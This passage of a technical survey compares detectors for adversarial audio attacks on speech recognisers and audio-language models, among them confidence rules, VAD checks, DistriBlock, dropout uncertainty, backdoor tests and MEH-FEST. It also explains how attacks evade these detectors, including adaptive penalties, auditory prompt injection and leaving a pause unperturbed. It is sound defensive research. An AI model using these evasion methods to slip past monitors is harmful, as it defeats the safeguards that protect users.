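Studies of Whisper large-v3 report very different hallucination rates, partly because they count different outputs as hallucinations. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any text produced on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 clips of city noise. On the same set, Aparin and colleagues counted only text that the built-in filter would let through. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) counted text that remained after a no-speech threshold of 0.6. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations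 Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, and ignored outputs that contained only punctuation. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) used 42 clips of room tone, the background sound of an empty room, at six noise levels.

| Study | Audio without speech | What counts | Share of clips |
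|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Any text | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Text that passes the built-in filter | about 96% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K | Text left after the no-speech threshold | 76.1% |
| Barański and colleagues | Everyday sounds, noise and silence | Text with letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | Room tone | Words | 61.9% |
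| Zolkepli | Room tone | Any output, even a full stop | 100% |

These rates don't translate directly into false-alarm rates for the quiet-confidence rule. City noise includes loud sounds such as jackhammers. The room-tone clips are the closest match, but there were only 42 of them, so the 61.9% rate (26 clips) has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Barański and colleagues used complete silence and generated white and pink noise between −30 and −2 dBFS. The faint attacks described so far peak at −34 dBFS or lower, which is quieter than any of that noise but not silent. Barański and colleagues also report a single rate for the whole collection, so we can't tell from their results how the rate changes with level.

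A model can also produce text with low confidence. Aparin and colleagues report that hallucinated text often has a high average log-probability, but the filter passes any segment with either a no-speech probability below 0.6 or an average log-probability above −1.0. Their 96% therefore includes text that passed with low confidence. None of these studies gives the distribution of confidence at each level, which a designer would need to set the thresholds.

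Some direct evidence suggests that Whisper's confidence measures are weak indicators of hallucination. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect hallucinations from Whisper's average log-probability, no-speech probability and compression ratio, which is high for repetitive text. The classifier's F1 score was only 23.6%, because the three values did not distinguish hallucinations from the effects of poor audio. Detecting an attack is a different task, but a rule that flags Whisper's confident predictions on quiet input would depend on much the same values.

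Whisper's hallucination rate also varies with the length of the input. Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 sounds to fixed lengths, and Whisper hallucinated on 52.1% of them at 1 second, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. A rule calibrated on ten-second clips could therefore produce far more false alarms on one-second clips, so the groups should separate recordings by length as well as level.

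Many hallucinations repeat the same phrases. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of those that Barański and colleagues collected. Neither phrase helps an attacker who wants a device to carry out a command, so a detector could treat such phrases on quiet input as ordinary errors. But people do say "thank you", so Barański and colleagues left common phrases off their removal list. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports that two phrases on its list caused all of the filter's false positives and never matched a real hallucination.

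#### Other recognisers and retrained versions

The severity of this problem depends on the recogniser. Wang and colleagues also ran UrbanSound8K through Conformer-CTC, which assigns characters to short stretches of sound and can leave a stretch blank. It output text for 13.52% of the clips. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers output text for 25.2% to 35.5% of a set of noise recordings. The paper's own system, which learns to estimate uncertainty in the signal, did so for 4.5%.

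Training can greatly reduce hallucinations, but it sometimes makes the model miss more real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that Mesolitica, a Malaysian developer, had trained partly on audio without speech. It output words for 16.7% of the room-tone clips but recovered only 41.1% of phrases that someone had really spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained Whisper on both silence with no text and recordings of a voice saying the commonly hallucinated phrases. The best version output words for one room-tone clip in 42 and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. With a recogniser like that, confident text on a quiet input would be rare enough to be worth flagging.

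### Comparing the model with a speech detector

A level measurement can't distinguish a distant voice from a hiss of equal loudness. A voice activity detector (VAD) is a small model that estimates whether each short stretch of sound contains speech. Comparing its result with the recogniser's output gives four combinations:

| | Recogniser outputs words | Recogniser outputs nothing |
|---|---|---|
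| VAD finds speech | Normal | Muting attack, or speech that the recogniser dropped |
| VAD finds no speech | Attack while nobody speaks, hallucination, or speech that the VAD missed | Normal |

Outputting words when a voice activity detector (VAD) finds no speech is a version of confident prediction on quiet input, with the VAD used instead of the signal level. Developers already combine VADs with confidence checks to suppress hallucinations. The Greek-English recogniser, for example, drops output when its VAD and its confidence checks both indicate that nobody is speaking.

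An alarm that flags confident predictions on quiet input would mostly catch hallucinations, not attacks. Zolkepli checked ordinary recordings, with no attacker involved, for two signs of failure: words where Silero, a widely used voice activity detector, found no speech, and tokens repeated six or more times in a row. These signs turned up in 54.7% of 8,000 clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, but in only 0.05% of clips from recordings of parliamentary speeches. A designer who tested the alarm only on clean speech would badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

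### The mirror rule for muting attacks

If a detector skips confident "silence" predictions, an attacker can evade it by aiming for that label. The muting clip of Raina and colleagues similarly makes Whisper output its end-of-text token first. The speech in the recording reveals the attack.

The mirror rule, a name used here for convenience, therefore looks for speech without words. Let s be the number of seconds of speech that the VAD finds, and w the number of words in the transcript:

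alarm if s ≥ s_min and w / s < r

The minimum s_min prevents an alarm over a cough or a single syllable. The designer sets r at a low quantile of the word rate in harmless speech. English at 150 words a minute has 2.5 words per second, so eight seconds of speech should give about 20 words. With r = 0.5, the detector would flag a transcript of those eight seconds if it were empty or had only three words, so the rule could also catch clips that let Whisper output a few words before stopping.

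Adding a separate condition on the end-of-text probability would probably make the mirror rule worse. The attack succeeds as soon as end-of-text is the most likely first token, so a threshold of 0.9 would miss an attack that reaches only 0.8. Without this condition, the rule needs only the audio and the transcript, so it also works with services that don't return probabilities.

The rule could work very well on clean speech. The attack by Raina and colleagues muted almost all of the audiobook recordings they tested, none of which gave an empty transcript without the attack. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that Whisper large-v3 rejected one of 2,620 clear audiobook recordings (0.04%) as containing no speech. These results come from separate experiments, but together they suggest that if the VAD finds the speech in such recordings, even a simple check for empty transcripts should catch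 nearly every attack with very few false alarms.

#### How reliable the VAD is

Reported VAD accuracy varies widely. Barański and colleagues added noises and other sounds to 80 recordings of speech, then used a VAD to remove the parts without speech before transcription. Silero cut the share of transcripts with detected hallucinations from 21.3% to 0.2%, while the older WebRTC VAD only reduced it to 12.5%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used the VAD from WhisperX, a toolkit built around Whisper, to reduce the average hallucination rate on three sets of non-speech audio from about 47% to 5.24%. But Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 61% for Silero on ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds. Each time a VAD mistakes a noise for speech and the recogniser correctly outputs nothing, the mirror rule raises a false alarm.

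Whispering can cause the opposite error, in which the VAD mistakes speech for silence. When Mansoor and colleagues put Silero in front of Whisper and discarded everything it judged to be silence, the word error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. A VAD that misses this much whispered speech would also miss many muting attacks on whispers. It would cause false alarms in the other comparison too, because a whisper that Whisper transcribes correctly would look like words without speech.

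#### When recognisers drop speech on their own

A transcript can be short without an attack. Zoom's recogniser and two from AssemblyAI omitted 26 to 28% of the whispered words in the same study. If most of those omissions fall in a few messages, those messages will look muted. Switching languages is also likely to cause false alarms. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and the self-hosted Whisper lost the non-English part of a two-language recording in 86 to 99% of cases, while a VAD would normally find speech in both parts. The Mesolitica model deleted 58% of clips with repeated speech in Zolkepli's tests, so the mirror rule would constantly flag its output. The designer has to set r separately for each recogniser, using the languages and speaking styles of its real users.

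No published test of the mirror rule seems to exist either. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) uses Silero to defend Whisper, but against backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a particular sound later triggers a wrong output. A VAD in front of Whisper might also stop a muting attack directly. If the VAD classes the clip as non-speech and cuts it out, Whisper receives only the user's voice. However, it might also cut out a user who is whispering.

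## Using the whole output distribution instead of one probability

The quiet-confidence rule uses only the probability of the top prediction, and it fires only when that probability is high. The model also calculates a probability for every other possible output, and some detectors for speech recognisers use those probabilities too. Researchers have tested these detectors much more thoroughly than the quiet-confidence rule. Two of them assume, unlike that rule, that an attack makes the recogniser less certain.

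### Entropy and divergence

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability:

H(p) = −Σ p_i · ln p_i

Entropy is 0 when one output has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of ln n when n outputs share it equally. Here are four invented distributions over five tokens.

| Distribution | Maximum | Median | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked: 0.96, then four at 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
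| One rival: 0.70, 0.27, then three at 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Several rivals: 0.70, then four at 0.075 | 0.70 | 0.075 | 1.03 |
| Flat: five at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

In the peaked distribution, the top token contributes −0.96 · ln 0.96 = 0.039 to the entropy and each of the other four contributes −0.01 · ln 0.01 = 0.046, for a total of 0.22. In the flat distribution, each token contributes 0.32, for a total of 1.61. The two middle distributions have the same confidence, so a confidence rule can't distinguish them, but their entropies differ.

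A speech recogniser produces one distribution per step, so a detector can also measure how much the distribution changes between steps. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares distributions p and q:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

It is 0 when p and q are identical, and it depends on their order. From the peaked distribution to the flat one it is 1.39, and from flat to peaked it is 2.08. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

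D_JS(p, q) = ½ D_KL(p‖m) + ½ D_KL(q‖m)

For the same pair it is 0.35 in either order, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

Neighbouring frames of a recording overlap, so their output distributions should be similar, and an attack might make them differ sharply. This argument is weaker for recognisers that output one token per step, because successive tokens usually differ anyway.

### DistriBlock: looking for an uncertain recogniser

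Matías Pizarro and colleagues presented *DistriBlock* at the 2024 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. At every step, their detector computes the median, maximum and minimum probability, the entropy, and the two divergences between that step and the next. It then takes the mean, median, minimum or maximum of each of these six values over the whole recording, which gives 24 possible scores.

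The simplest version uses one score. The designer fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the scores of harmless recordings, and the detector flags a new recording if its score s has a low probability density under that distribution. The density is low on both sides of the mean, so the rule amounts to

alarm if |s − μ| > kσ

where k sets the sensitivity. The rule therefore also flags a recogniser that is unusually certain, although the idea behind it predicts the opposite. It needs no attacked recordings for calibration. Another version takes a majority vote among three to nine such rules, and a third feeds the scores into a small neural network trained on 80 attacked and 80 harmless recordings. The detectors added about 20 milliseconds per recording on a data-centre graphics card.

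Pizarro and colleagues tested seven English, German, Italian and Mandarin recognisers built on three architectures. For each attack and recogniser, they compared 100 harmless recordings of up to five seconds with 100 attacked versions. Two of the attacks are targeted. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a quiet perturbation that makes the recogniser output a sentence of the attacker's choice. The psychoacoustic attack then reshapes the perturbation so that louder speech at nearby frequencies hides it from a listener. On average, these perturbations peaked 31 to 54 dB below the speech, depending on the recogniser.

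The other three attacks only try to make the transcript wrong. One uses projected gradient descent, the Kenansville attack removes selected frequency components, and the genetic attack searches by trial and error without gradients. The table shows AUC averaged over the seven recognisers. The single score is the median probability at each step, averaged over the recording.

| Comparison | Single score | Neural network |
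|---|---|---|
| Clean speech and Carlini-Wagner | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Noisy speech and Carlini-Wagner | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Clean speech and psychoacoustic | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Clean speech and projected gradient descent | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Clean speech and Kenansville | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clean speech and genetic | 0.60 | 0.69 |

For comparison, noise flooding, the older method that adds noise until the transcript changes, separated clean speech from Carlini-Wagner attacks with an AUC of 0.90.

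Pizarro and colleagues found it surprising that the median works so well, and say that the result still needs an explanation. In a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, the recogniser assigns almost no probability to the median token, so the score measures how much probability ends up on irrelevant tokens. Mean entropy, which is easier to interpret, did about as well, while the two divergences were less effective.

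The uncertainty may arise because the attacker in a targeted attack keeps shrinking the perturbation as long as the recogniser still outputs the chosen sentence. In the final version, that sentence is probably only slightly more likely than the alternatives under the recogniser's output distribution.

#### From AUC to alarms

A detector with an AUC of 0.99 may catch fewer attacks in use than that figure suggests. Pizarro and colleagues also set thresholds that aimed for a false positive rate of at most 1% while catching at least half of the attacks. The single-score detector classified 91.6% of recordings correctly, with a false positive rate of about 1%, averaged over both targeted attacks and over clean and noisy speech. Half the recordings were attacked, so it caught about 84% of the attacks. It caught about 97% of attacks on the English transformer but only 64% of those on an English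 recogniser with a separate language model.

For the three untargeted attacks, the detector couldn't meet both requirements. Its average false positive rate rose to 49%, too high for a voice assistant. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that the genetic attack is hard to detect because it changes little of the text. It altered 18% to 44% of the words, depending on the recogniser, while projected gradient descent produced word error rates of 90% or more.

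Harmless noise also makes a recogniser less certain. Adding background noise and echoes to the Italian recordings raised the word error rate from 15.7% to 31.7% and lowered the single-score AUC from 0.998 to 0.969. A detector calibrated on clean speech could therefore flag ordinary speech in a noisy kitchen as an attack.

#### The adaptive test

Pizarro and colleagues' adaptive attack added a penalty that pulls the detector's score towards its average for harmless audio. This cut the single-score detector's accuracy to 45%, slightly worse than guessing. But the new perturbations were much louder, peaking only 5 to 18 dB below the speech. To catch them, the researchers passed each recording through a 7 kHz low-pass filter and a noise remover, and compared the transcripts before and after. On clean speech, this check's accuracy averaged 88 to 97%, depending on the version of the detector.

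Their supplementary results cast some doubt on their conclusion that adaptive attacks are either detectable or so noisy that filtering reveals them. With a different penalty schedule, the perturbation on the English recogniser without a language model peaked 24 dB below the speech, compared with 33 dB for the ordinary attack, and the detector's AUC was 0.53. On the Italian recogniser, the perturbation peaked 27 dB below the speech and the AUC was 0.47. The filtering results come from louder attacks than these. The same schedule worked badly against a Mandarin recogniser, where the AUC stayed at 0.91.

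### Running the recogniser with random units switched off

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is in a single run. Another approach is to disturb the model slightly and check whether it still gives the same answer. One way to do this is with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units and which developers normally use only during training. In *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020) left dropout on and ran the recogniser DeepSpeech 50 times on each recording, with a 10% chance of switching off each affected unit.

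The detector compares the 50 transcripts by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into another. It picks the transcript with the smallest average distance to the others and measures how far each of the 50 is from it. Most distances are 0 if the recogniser outputs "turn on the light" nearly every time, but they spread out if the transcripts vary. A simple classifier then uses four statistics of this spread to decide whether the recording is adversarial.

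| Attack | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.5% |
| Psychoacoustic | 92.0% |
| Computed to survive dropout | 88.5% |
| Computed to survive noise removal | 88.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner added to city sounds instead of speech | 93.9% |

Jayashankar and colleagues trained the classifier on the dropout-resistant attack and tested it on all of the first four attacks. They used 500 speech recordings of about five seconds each, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. They trained a separate classifier for city sounds. A classifier trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack also detected every published example of a universal perturbation that they tried. This result is the most relevant to an always-on attack, but they don't say how many examples they tried.

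The detector's accuracy depends heavily on the dropout rate. At 5%, the rate DeepSpeech's developers used in training, its accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner attack was only 76.7%. A rate of 10% also made the detector harder to evade, because attacks computed with that rate almost always failed to produce the target sentence. The dropout-resistant attack in the table therefore used 5%, while the detector used 10%. Running recognition fifty times takes about fifty times as much computation unless the detector can reuse part of it.

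In a preliminary comparison, Jayashankar and colleagues found that a detector based on entropy was 90.5% accurate on the Carlini-Wagner attack and 88.0% accurate on the dropout-resistant one. Comparing transcripts worked clearly better on the first attack but nearly the same on the second.

#### Backdoors leave an unusually stable output

Stable predictions can also be a sign of an attack. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses the training data to make a model produce a chosen output whenever a trigger sound is present. *SpeechGuard* (2026) adapts a detector called STRIP to speech. The detector makes many copies of a recording, adds a strong disturbance to each, and measures the entropy of the predictions. Predictions for a harmless recording vary from copy to copy, but a trigger keeps producing the same one. The detector therefore flags a recording when entropy is unusually low.

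*GhostWord* (2026) notes that when this test is applied to speech recognition, disturbing the whole recording also changes the other words, and their variation can hide the stable response to the trigger. The study instead disturbed one segment at a time, 1,000 times, and measured the entropy of the word at that position.

Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a backdoor is a change the attacker has made to the model itself. Still, an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't treat high entropy as the only warning sign.

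### Unusual activation inside the network

The detector by Akinwande and colleagues compares how strongly a new recording activates each internal unit of the network with how strongly clean background recordings do. Each unit's p-value is the share of clean recordings that activate it at least as strongly as the new one, so a low p-value means unusually high activation.

Individual units often have low p-values by chance, so the detector looks for a large group of them. It sorts the units by p-value and scores the k lowest as

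score = k · ln(1/α_k)

where α_k is the largest p-value in the group. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. On a typical clean recording, about 50 have p-values up to 0.05, which gives a score of 50 · 3.0 = 150. If an attack raises the number to 300, the score becomes 899. The detector keeps the highest score over all values of k. Even a clean recording reaches about 368 this way, so the score means something only in comparison with other clean recordings.

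The best AUC of 0.98 comes from one of four layers tested in DeepSpeech. The full results for the Carlini-Wagner attack vary enormously:

| Layer, in the order listed | Common Voice recordings | LibriSpeech recordings |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.283 | 0.568 |
| Second | 0.158 | 0.038 |
| Third | 0.973 | 0.982 |
| Fourth | 0.903 | 0.527 |

The second layer's AUC of 0.038 means that attacked recordings almost always scored lower than clean ones. The layer therefore does contain information, and a detector that flagged low scores would have an AUC of 0.962. Even within one network, the direction of the effect depends on where the detector measures it.

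A designer would have to use separate data to choose the layer, or the direction for each layer. On a second recogniser, Lingvo, the best layer had an AUC of only 0.755 against the psychoacoustic attack. Akinwande and colleagues argue that an attacker would need an enormous amount of computation to evade their detector, but they didn't try such an attack.

### Confident wrong answers from multimodal models

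More recent experiments cover models that answer questions about sound, often together with video or text. An attack on these models can succeed without making them noticeably less confident.

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that use video, sound and text by changing only the sound. They used a single ten-second perturbation, repeated for longer recordings. This resembles an always-on perturbation, but it isn't faint. The amplitude limits ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, and 0.3 is already about −10 dBFS. In the strongest attack, the perturbation had about four times the energy of the original sound.

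That attack combined six objectives, such as lowering the probability of the correct answer and increasing the model's attention to the audio. On AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, it changed 96.03% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers then measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer. In AVSD, the second test in the table, the model describes a video.

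| Attack objective | AVQA, clean | AVQA, attacked | AVSD, clean | AVSD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six combined | 0.930 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.642 |
| Change how the model encodes audio | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.660 | 0.650 |
| Increase attention to audio | 0.935 | 0.712 | 0.650 | 0.660 |
| Lower the correct answer's probability | 0.816 | 0.756 | 0.650 | 0.640 |

These averages include only successful attacks, so the clean values vary between objectives. Confidence fell on AVQA under every objective, by 0.06 to 0.22. On AVSD it never changed by more than 0.01, and it rose by 0.01 under three objectives. For a third test, about musical performances, the column headings imply that confidence rose, but the sign of the listed differences implies that it fell.

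The AVSD result may be due to the length of the answers. Most words in a fluent description are easy to predict from the words before them, whether or not the description is true. Averaging also hides a single uncertain word. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.95 and one has 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.88, while the minimum is 0.2. A detector for long answers should therefore use more than the average.

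Hussain and colleagues conclude that monitoring output uncertainty would have difficulty catching such attacks. Their averages make this plausible but don't prove it, because detection also depends on how much confidence varies between harmless answers, which they don't report. If confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for clean and attacked inputs, a drop of 0.08 in average confidence gives an AUC of about 0.71 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but over 0.99 when it is 0.02.

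*From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) shows that a model's confidence can reveal little about the damage done by interference. The study added low-frequency interference to the input of audio-language models, which take sound and text and answer in text. On MMAU, a test of audio understanding, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.805 to 0.170, but confidence in the answer the model gave fell only to 0.636. On RAVDESS, a set of emotional speech and song recordings, the correct answer's probability fell from 0.824 to 0.017, but confidence in the chosen answer fell only to 0.777. Without the correct answer, a detector would have only the confidence to use.

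#### Where attention worked better

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make an audio-language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's, and tests several ways to detect these attacks.

One detector masks part of the audio and measures how much the model's output distribution changes, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how much audio it masked. Its equal error rate was 21 to 36%, meaning it missed that share of attacks and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless inputs when the threshold was set to make the two rates equal. Other versions that filtered, resampled or otherwise distorted the audio had AUCs below 0.6. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the model's overconfidence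 in attacked audio, which keeps its output fairly stable under masking.

A detector based on attention did much better. Attention weights determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next output. The attacks shifted attention from the user's request to the audio. A simple classifier trained on this shift caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of the inputs it flagged were adversarial. When the attacker reduced the shift to avoid detection, these figures fell to 69% and 90%, while the attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points.

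### Testing for changes in both directions

Whether an attack raises or lowers the model's confidence seems to depend mainly on what the attacker optimises and what kind of output the model produces. When the attacker wants a particular transcript and makes the perturbation as small as possible, the recogniser's confidence usually falls. Confidence also falls somewhat when the attacker wants any wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, but it may not change at all when the model generates a long description. An attacker who directly optimises for a high target probability may produce confident errors, and a backdoor trigger can make the output more stable than normal.

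None of these experiments shows the large rise in confidence that the quiet-confidence rule requires, but they don't rule it out, because they don't examine quiet inputs separately. Confidence could also change in a different direction on quiet inputs, since a model that is normally uncertain about near-silence has more room for its confidence to rise than one that is already 93% confident.

A designer who doesn't know the direction can divide the false positive rate α between both ends of the harmless distribution:

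alarm if s < Q(α/2) or s > Q(1 − α/2)

Q is a quantile of the scores on harmless recordings in the same loudness group. Quantiles are safer than multiples of the standard deviation, because confidences often bunch near 1 and don't follow a normal distribution.

Checking both directions makes the detector a little less sensitive in each. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the false positive rate is 1%. A one-sided test then raises an alarm at 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, and a two-sided test at 2.58. If an attack shifts the score by three standard deviations in the expected direction, the one-sided test catches 75% of attacks and the two-sided test 66%. If the shift goes the other way, the one-sided test catches practically none, while the two-sided test still catches 66%.

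Neither test helps when an attack leaves confidence unchanged, as in the video descriptions. Entropy might still change, since outputs with the same confidence can have different entropy. If it doesn't, detection requires activations, attention weights or repeated runs with dropout, which usually only the model's operator can get.

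## Finding faint noise in the pauses of a recording

MEH-FEST needs only the recording, unlike the detectors in the previous section, which also have to run the recording through the model, some of them many times. It measures how much sound remains above 7 kHz in the quietest moment of the recording and raises an alarm if there is too much. Zesheng Chen's *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) describes the detector, tests it and then tries to defeat it.

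MEH-FEST is the published method most similar to the persistence rule. The minimum high-frequency energy over a clip exceeds a threshold only if every window does, so an alarm means that some high-frequency sound was present throughout the clip. But the clip lasts only seconds, and signals that last for minutes need a different method.

The detector's target is FAKEBOB, an attack that Chen, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) to make a speaker recognition system accept a stranger as an enrolled speaker. FAKEBOB adds random noise to a recording, observes how the system's score changes, and uses those changes to adjust the recording until the score reaches the acceptance threshold. (Zesheng Chen was not one of its designers.)

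### Why FAKEBOB leaves noise in the pauses

At each step, FAKEBOB makes 50 copies of the recording, adds different random noise u_j to each, and asks the system to score them all. From the scores it estimates the gradient:

g = 1/(50h) · Σ_j f(x + h·u_j) · u_j

Here h is 0.001, and f is the amount by which the score falls short of the threshold. The attack then takes a step of projected gradient descent, using only the sign of g for each sample. With the usual limit of 0.002 (−54 dBFS), it succeeded in 99% of attempts against each of two open-source speaker verifiers, averaging about 4,200 score requests for one and 1,950 for the other.

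FAKEBOB adds noise even where it doesn't help the attack. If a sample in a pause has no influence on the score, its true gradient is zero, but its estimated gradient is a weighted sum of 50 random numbers, which is almost never exactly zero. FAKEBOB uses only the sign of the estimate, so it changes that sample as much as any other. The pauses therefore fill with nearly random noise.

The spectrograms in *Defending against FakeBob Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems with Noise-Adding* (Zesheng Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2022) also show that the perturbation looks like white noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, and that it covers the whole recording.

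A rule based on high confidence would have much less evidence to use, because FAKEBOB by default stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold. The accepted recording's score is therefore just high enough to pass.

### Computing the minimum

MEH-FEST cuts the clip into windows of 25 milliseconds and applies a Fourier transform to each. For window t, it adds up the energy at all frequencies above 7 kHz, and then it takes the lowest result in the clip:

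E_t = Σ |X_t(k)|², over all frequencies k above 7 kHz

M = min_t E_t

The name abbreviates this: minimum energy in high frequencies, from the short-time Fourier transform.

The choice of frequencies matters because most of the energy in speech lies below them. Some sounds, such as "s", can still have a lot of energy above 7 kHz, so an average over the clip would depend heavily on how many of them the speaker made. The minimum avoids these sounds and usually falls in a pause, where there is the least sound to mask a perturbation.

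In one pause that Zesheng Chen examined, the energy was 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ in the original recording and 5.6 × 10⁻³ in the attacked one, about 730 times as much. The table combines this pause with two invented windows of speech.

| Window | Original | Attacked throughout | Attacked except in the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "s" (invented) | 0.4 | 0.4056 | 0.4056 |
| Vowel (invented) | 0.002 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
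| Pause | 0.0000077 | 0.0056 | 0.0000077 |
| Minimum | 0.0000077 | 0.0056 | 0.0000077 |

The attack barely changes the "s" but greatly changes the minimum. The detector's main weakness, shown in the last column, is that a single untouched window restores the original minimum.

To set the threshold, the designer computes M for a set of trusted clips and adds three standard deviations to the mean. Zesheng Chen's trusted clips had a mean of 4.19 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard deviation of 3.68 × 10⁻⁵, so the threshold is

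T = 4.19 × 10⁻⁵ + 3 · 3.68 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.52 × 10⁻⁴

The original pause in the example measures about one-twentieth of this threshold, and the attacked pause measures about 37 times the threshold. Calibration doesn't require attacked recordings or access to the verifier.

#### The faintest noise it can find

Zesheng Chen derives a detectable noise level of 2.72 × 10⁻⁴, or about −71 dBFS. This is nine steps of 16-bit audio and roughly a seventh of FAKEBOB's usual limit on the noise it adds.

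Standard signal processing leads to nearly the same figure. White noise with an RMS level of σ gives each frequency an average energy of σ² · Σw², where w is the window function that fades each stretch of sound in and out. Zesheng Chen, Chang and colleagues use a 400-sample Hann window for their spectrograms, for which Σw² is 150. They also use a 512-point transform, which has 33 frequencies from 7 to 8 kHz. If MEH-FEST uses the same settings, the average energy in a window is

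150 · 33 · σ² = 4,950σ²

But the detector uses the lowest window, not the average one. The energy of random noise in this band fluctuates by about a quarter from window to window, and the lowest of several hundred windows has only about 0.4 times the average, or roughly 2,000σ². Setting this equal to the threshold gives

σ = √(1.52 × 10⁻⁴ / 2,000) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁴

A longer clip has more windows, so its minimum is slightly lower and faint noise is a little harder to detect. The calculation also leaves out any noise already in the recording. That noise adds to the perturbation's energy, so some attacks just below the limit will still set off the alarm.

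### Nearly perfect results on unmodified attacks

MEH-FEST raised no alarm on 120 harmless clips and missed one of 1,872 FAKEBOB attacks. It took 3.37 milliseconds per clip.

The miss rate is convincing for this attack, but the false positive rate is much less certain. The highest value among the 120 harmless clips was 1.51 × 10⁻⁴, about 1% below the threshold, so a slightly noisier recording would have caused a false alarm. Zero false alarms in 120 clips is also consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 2.5%.

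With a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, the formula would also flag more harmless clips here than the 0.13% or so expected from a normal distribution. A normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of these clips would give one clip in eight a negative energy, which is impossible, so the real distribution must have a longer tail on the high side. For an exponential distribution, where the standard deviation equals the mean, 1.8% of harmless clips would exceed the threshold. As with confidences, a quantile would be safer, and so would applying the formula to the logarithm of the energy.

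### Attacks that avoid the detector

Zesheng Chen tested two ways of evading MEH-FEST. An attacker can make the perturbation too faint for the detector to find, or leave it out of some windows.

#### A quieter perturbation

At a perturbation limit of 0.00025, the RMS level can't exceed 0.00025 either. This is just below the detectable level of 0.000272, so MEH-FEST missed 93.16% of these attacks. But the attack success rate fell to 42.06%, because such a small perturbation often can't raise the score far enough. Between 35% and 42% of the attempts could have both fooled the verifier and gone undetected, depending on how the two results overlap.

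Adding random noise to every recording before verification reduced the attack success rate further, to 7.35%. FAKEBOB's perturbation looks random but is carefully computed, and a little extra noise can push a score that barely passed back below the threshold.

In a separate paper on this second defence, Zesheng Chen, Chang and colleagues computed attacks on a verifier without the defence, then tested them on the same verifier with noise of standard deviation 0.002 added to each recording.

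| Perturbation limit | Attack success rate with added noise |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 9.28% |
| 0.001 | 14.17% |
| 0.002 | 33.45% |
| 0.005 | 72.72% |

Added noise works best against the faintest perturbations, which MEH-FEST misses. MEH-FEST detects the louder ones that survive the noise, so an attacker who raises the perturbation limit to overcome the noise becomes easier to detect. MEH-FEST has to run before the noise is added, because noise at 0.002 is more than seven times the level it can detect and would set off an alarm on every clip.

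The noise also affects legitimate users, though only slightly at this level. It raised the verifier's equal error rate from 6.20% to 7.14%. With noise of 0.005, the rate reached 11.57%.

An attacker can prepare for the added noise by aiming for a score well above the threshold. Zesheng Chen, Chang and colleagues tested this at a limit of 0.002. Aiming 10% above the threshold raised the attack success rate from 33.45% to 39.40%, and aiming 30% above raised it to 49.81%. Generating the attacks took about 45 hours in total instead of 31.

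These results make the 7.35% figure less reassuring, but they don't show that the combination fails, because MEH-FEST should catch most attacks at that limit. The raised-score tests in the noise-adding paper all used a limit of 0.002. A better test would aim for a higher score at a limit of 0.00025, though the attacker may not be able to raise the score much further with so small a perturbation.

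#### Leaving some windows alone

An attacker can defeat the original detector by leaving a single window unperturbed, without making the rest of the perturbation any quieter. A pause is the natural window to choose because it contains little information about who is speaking.

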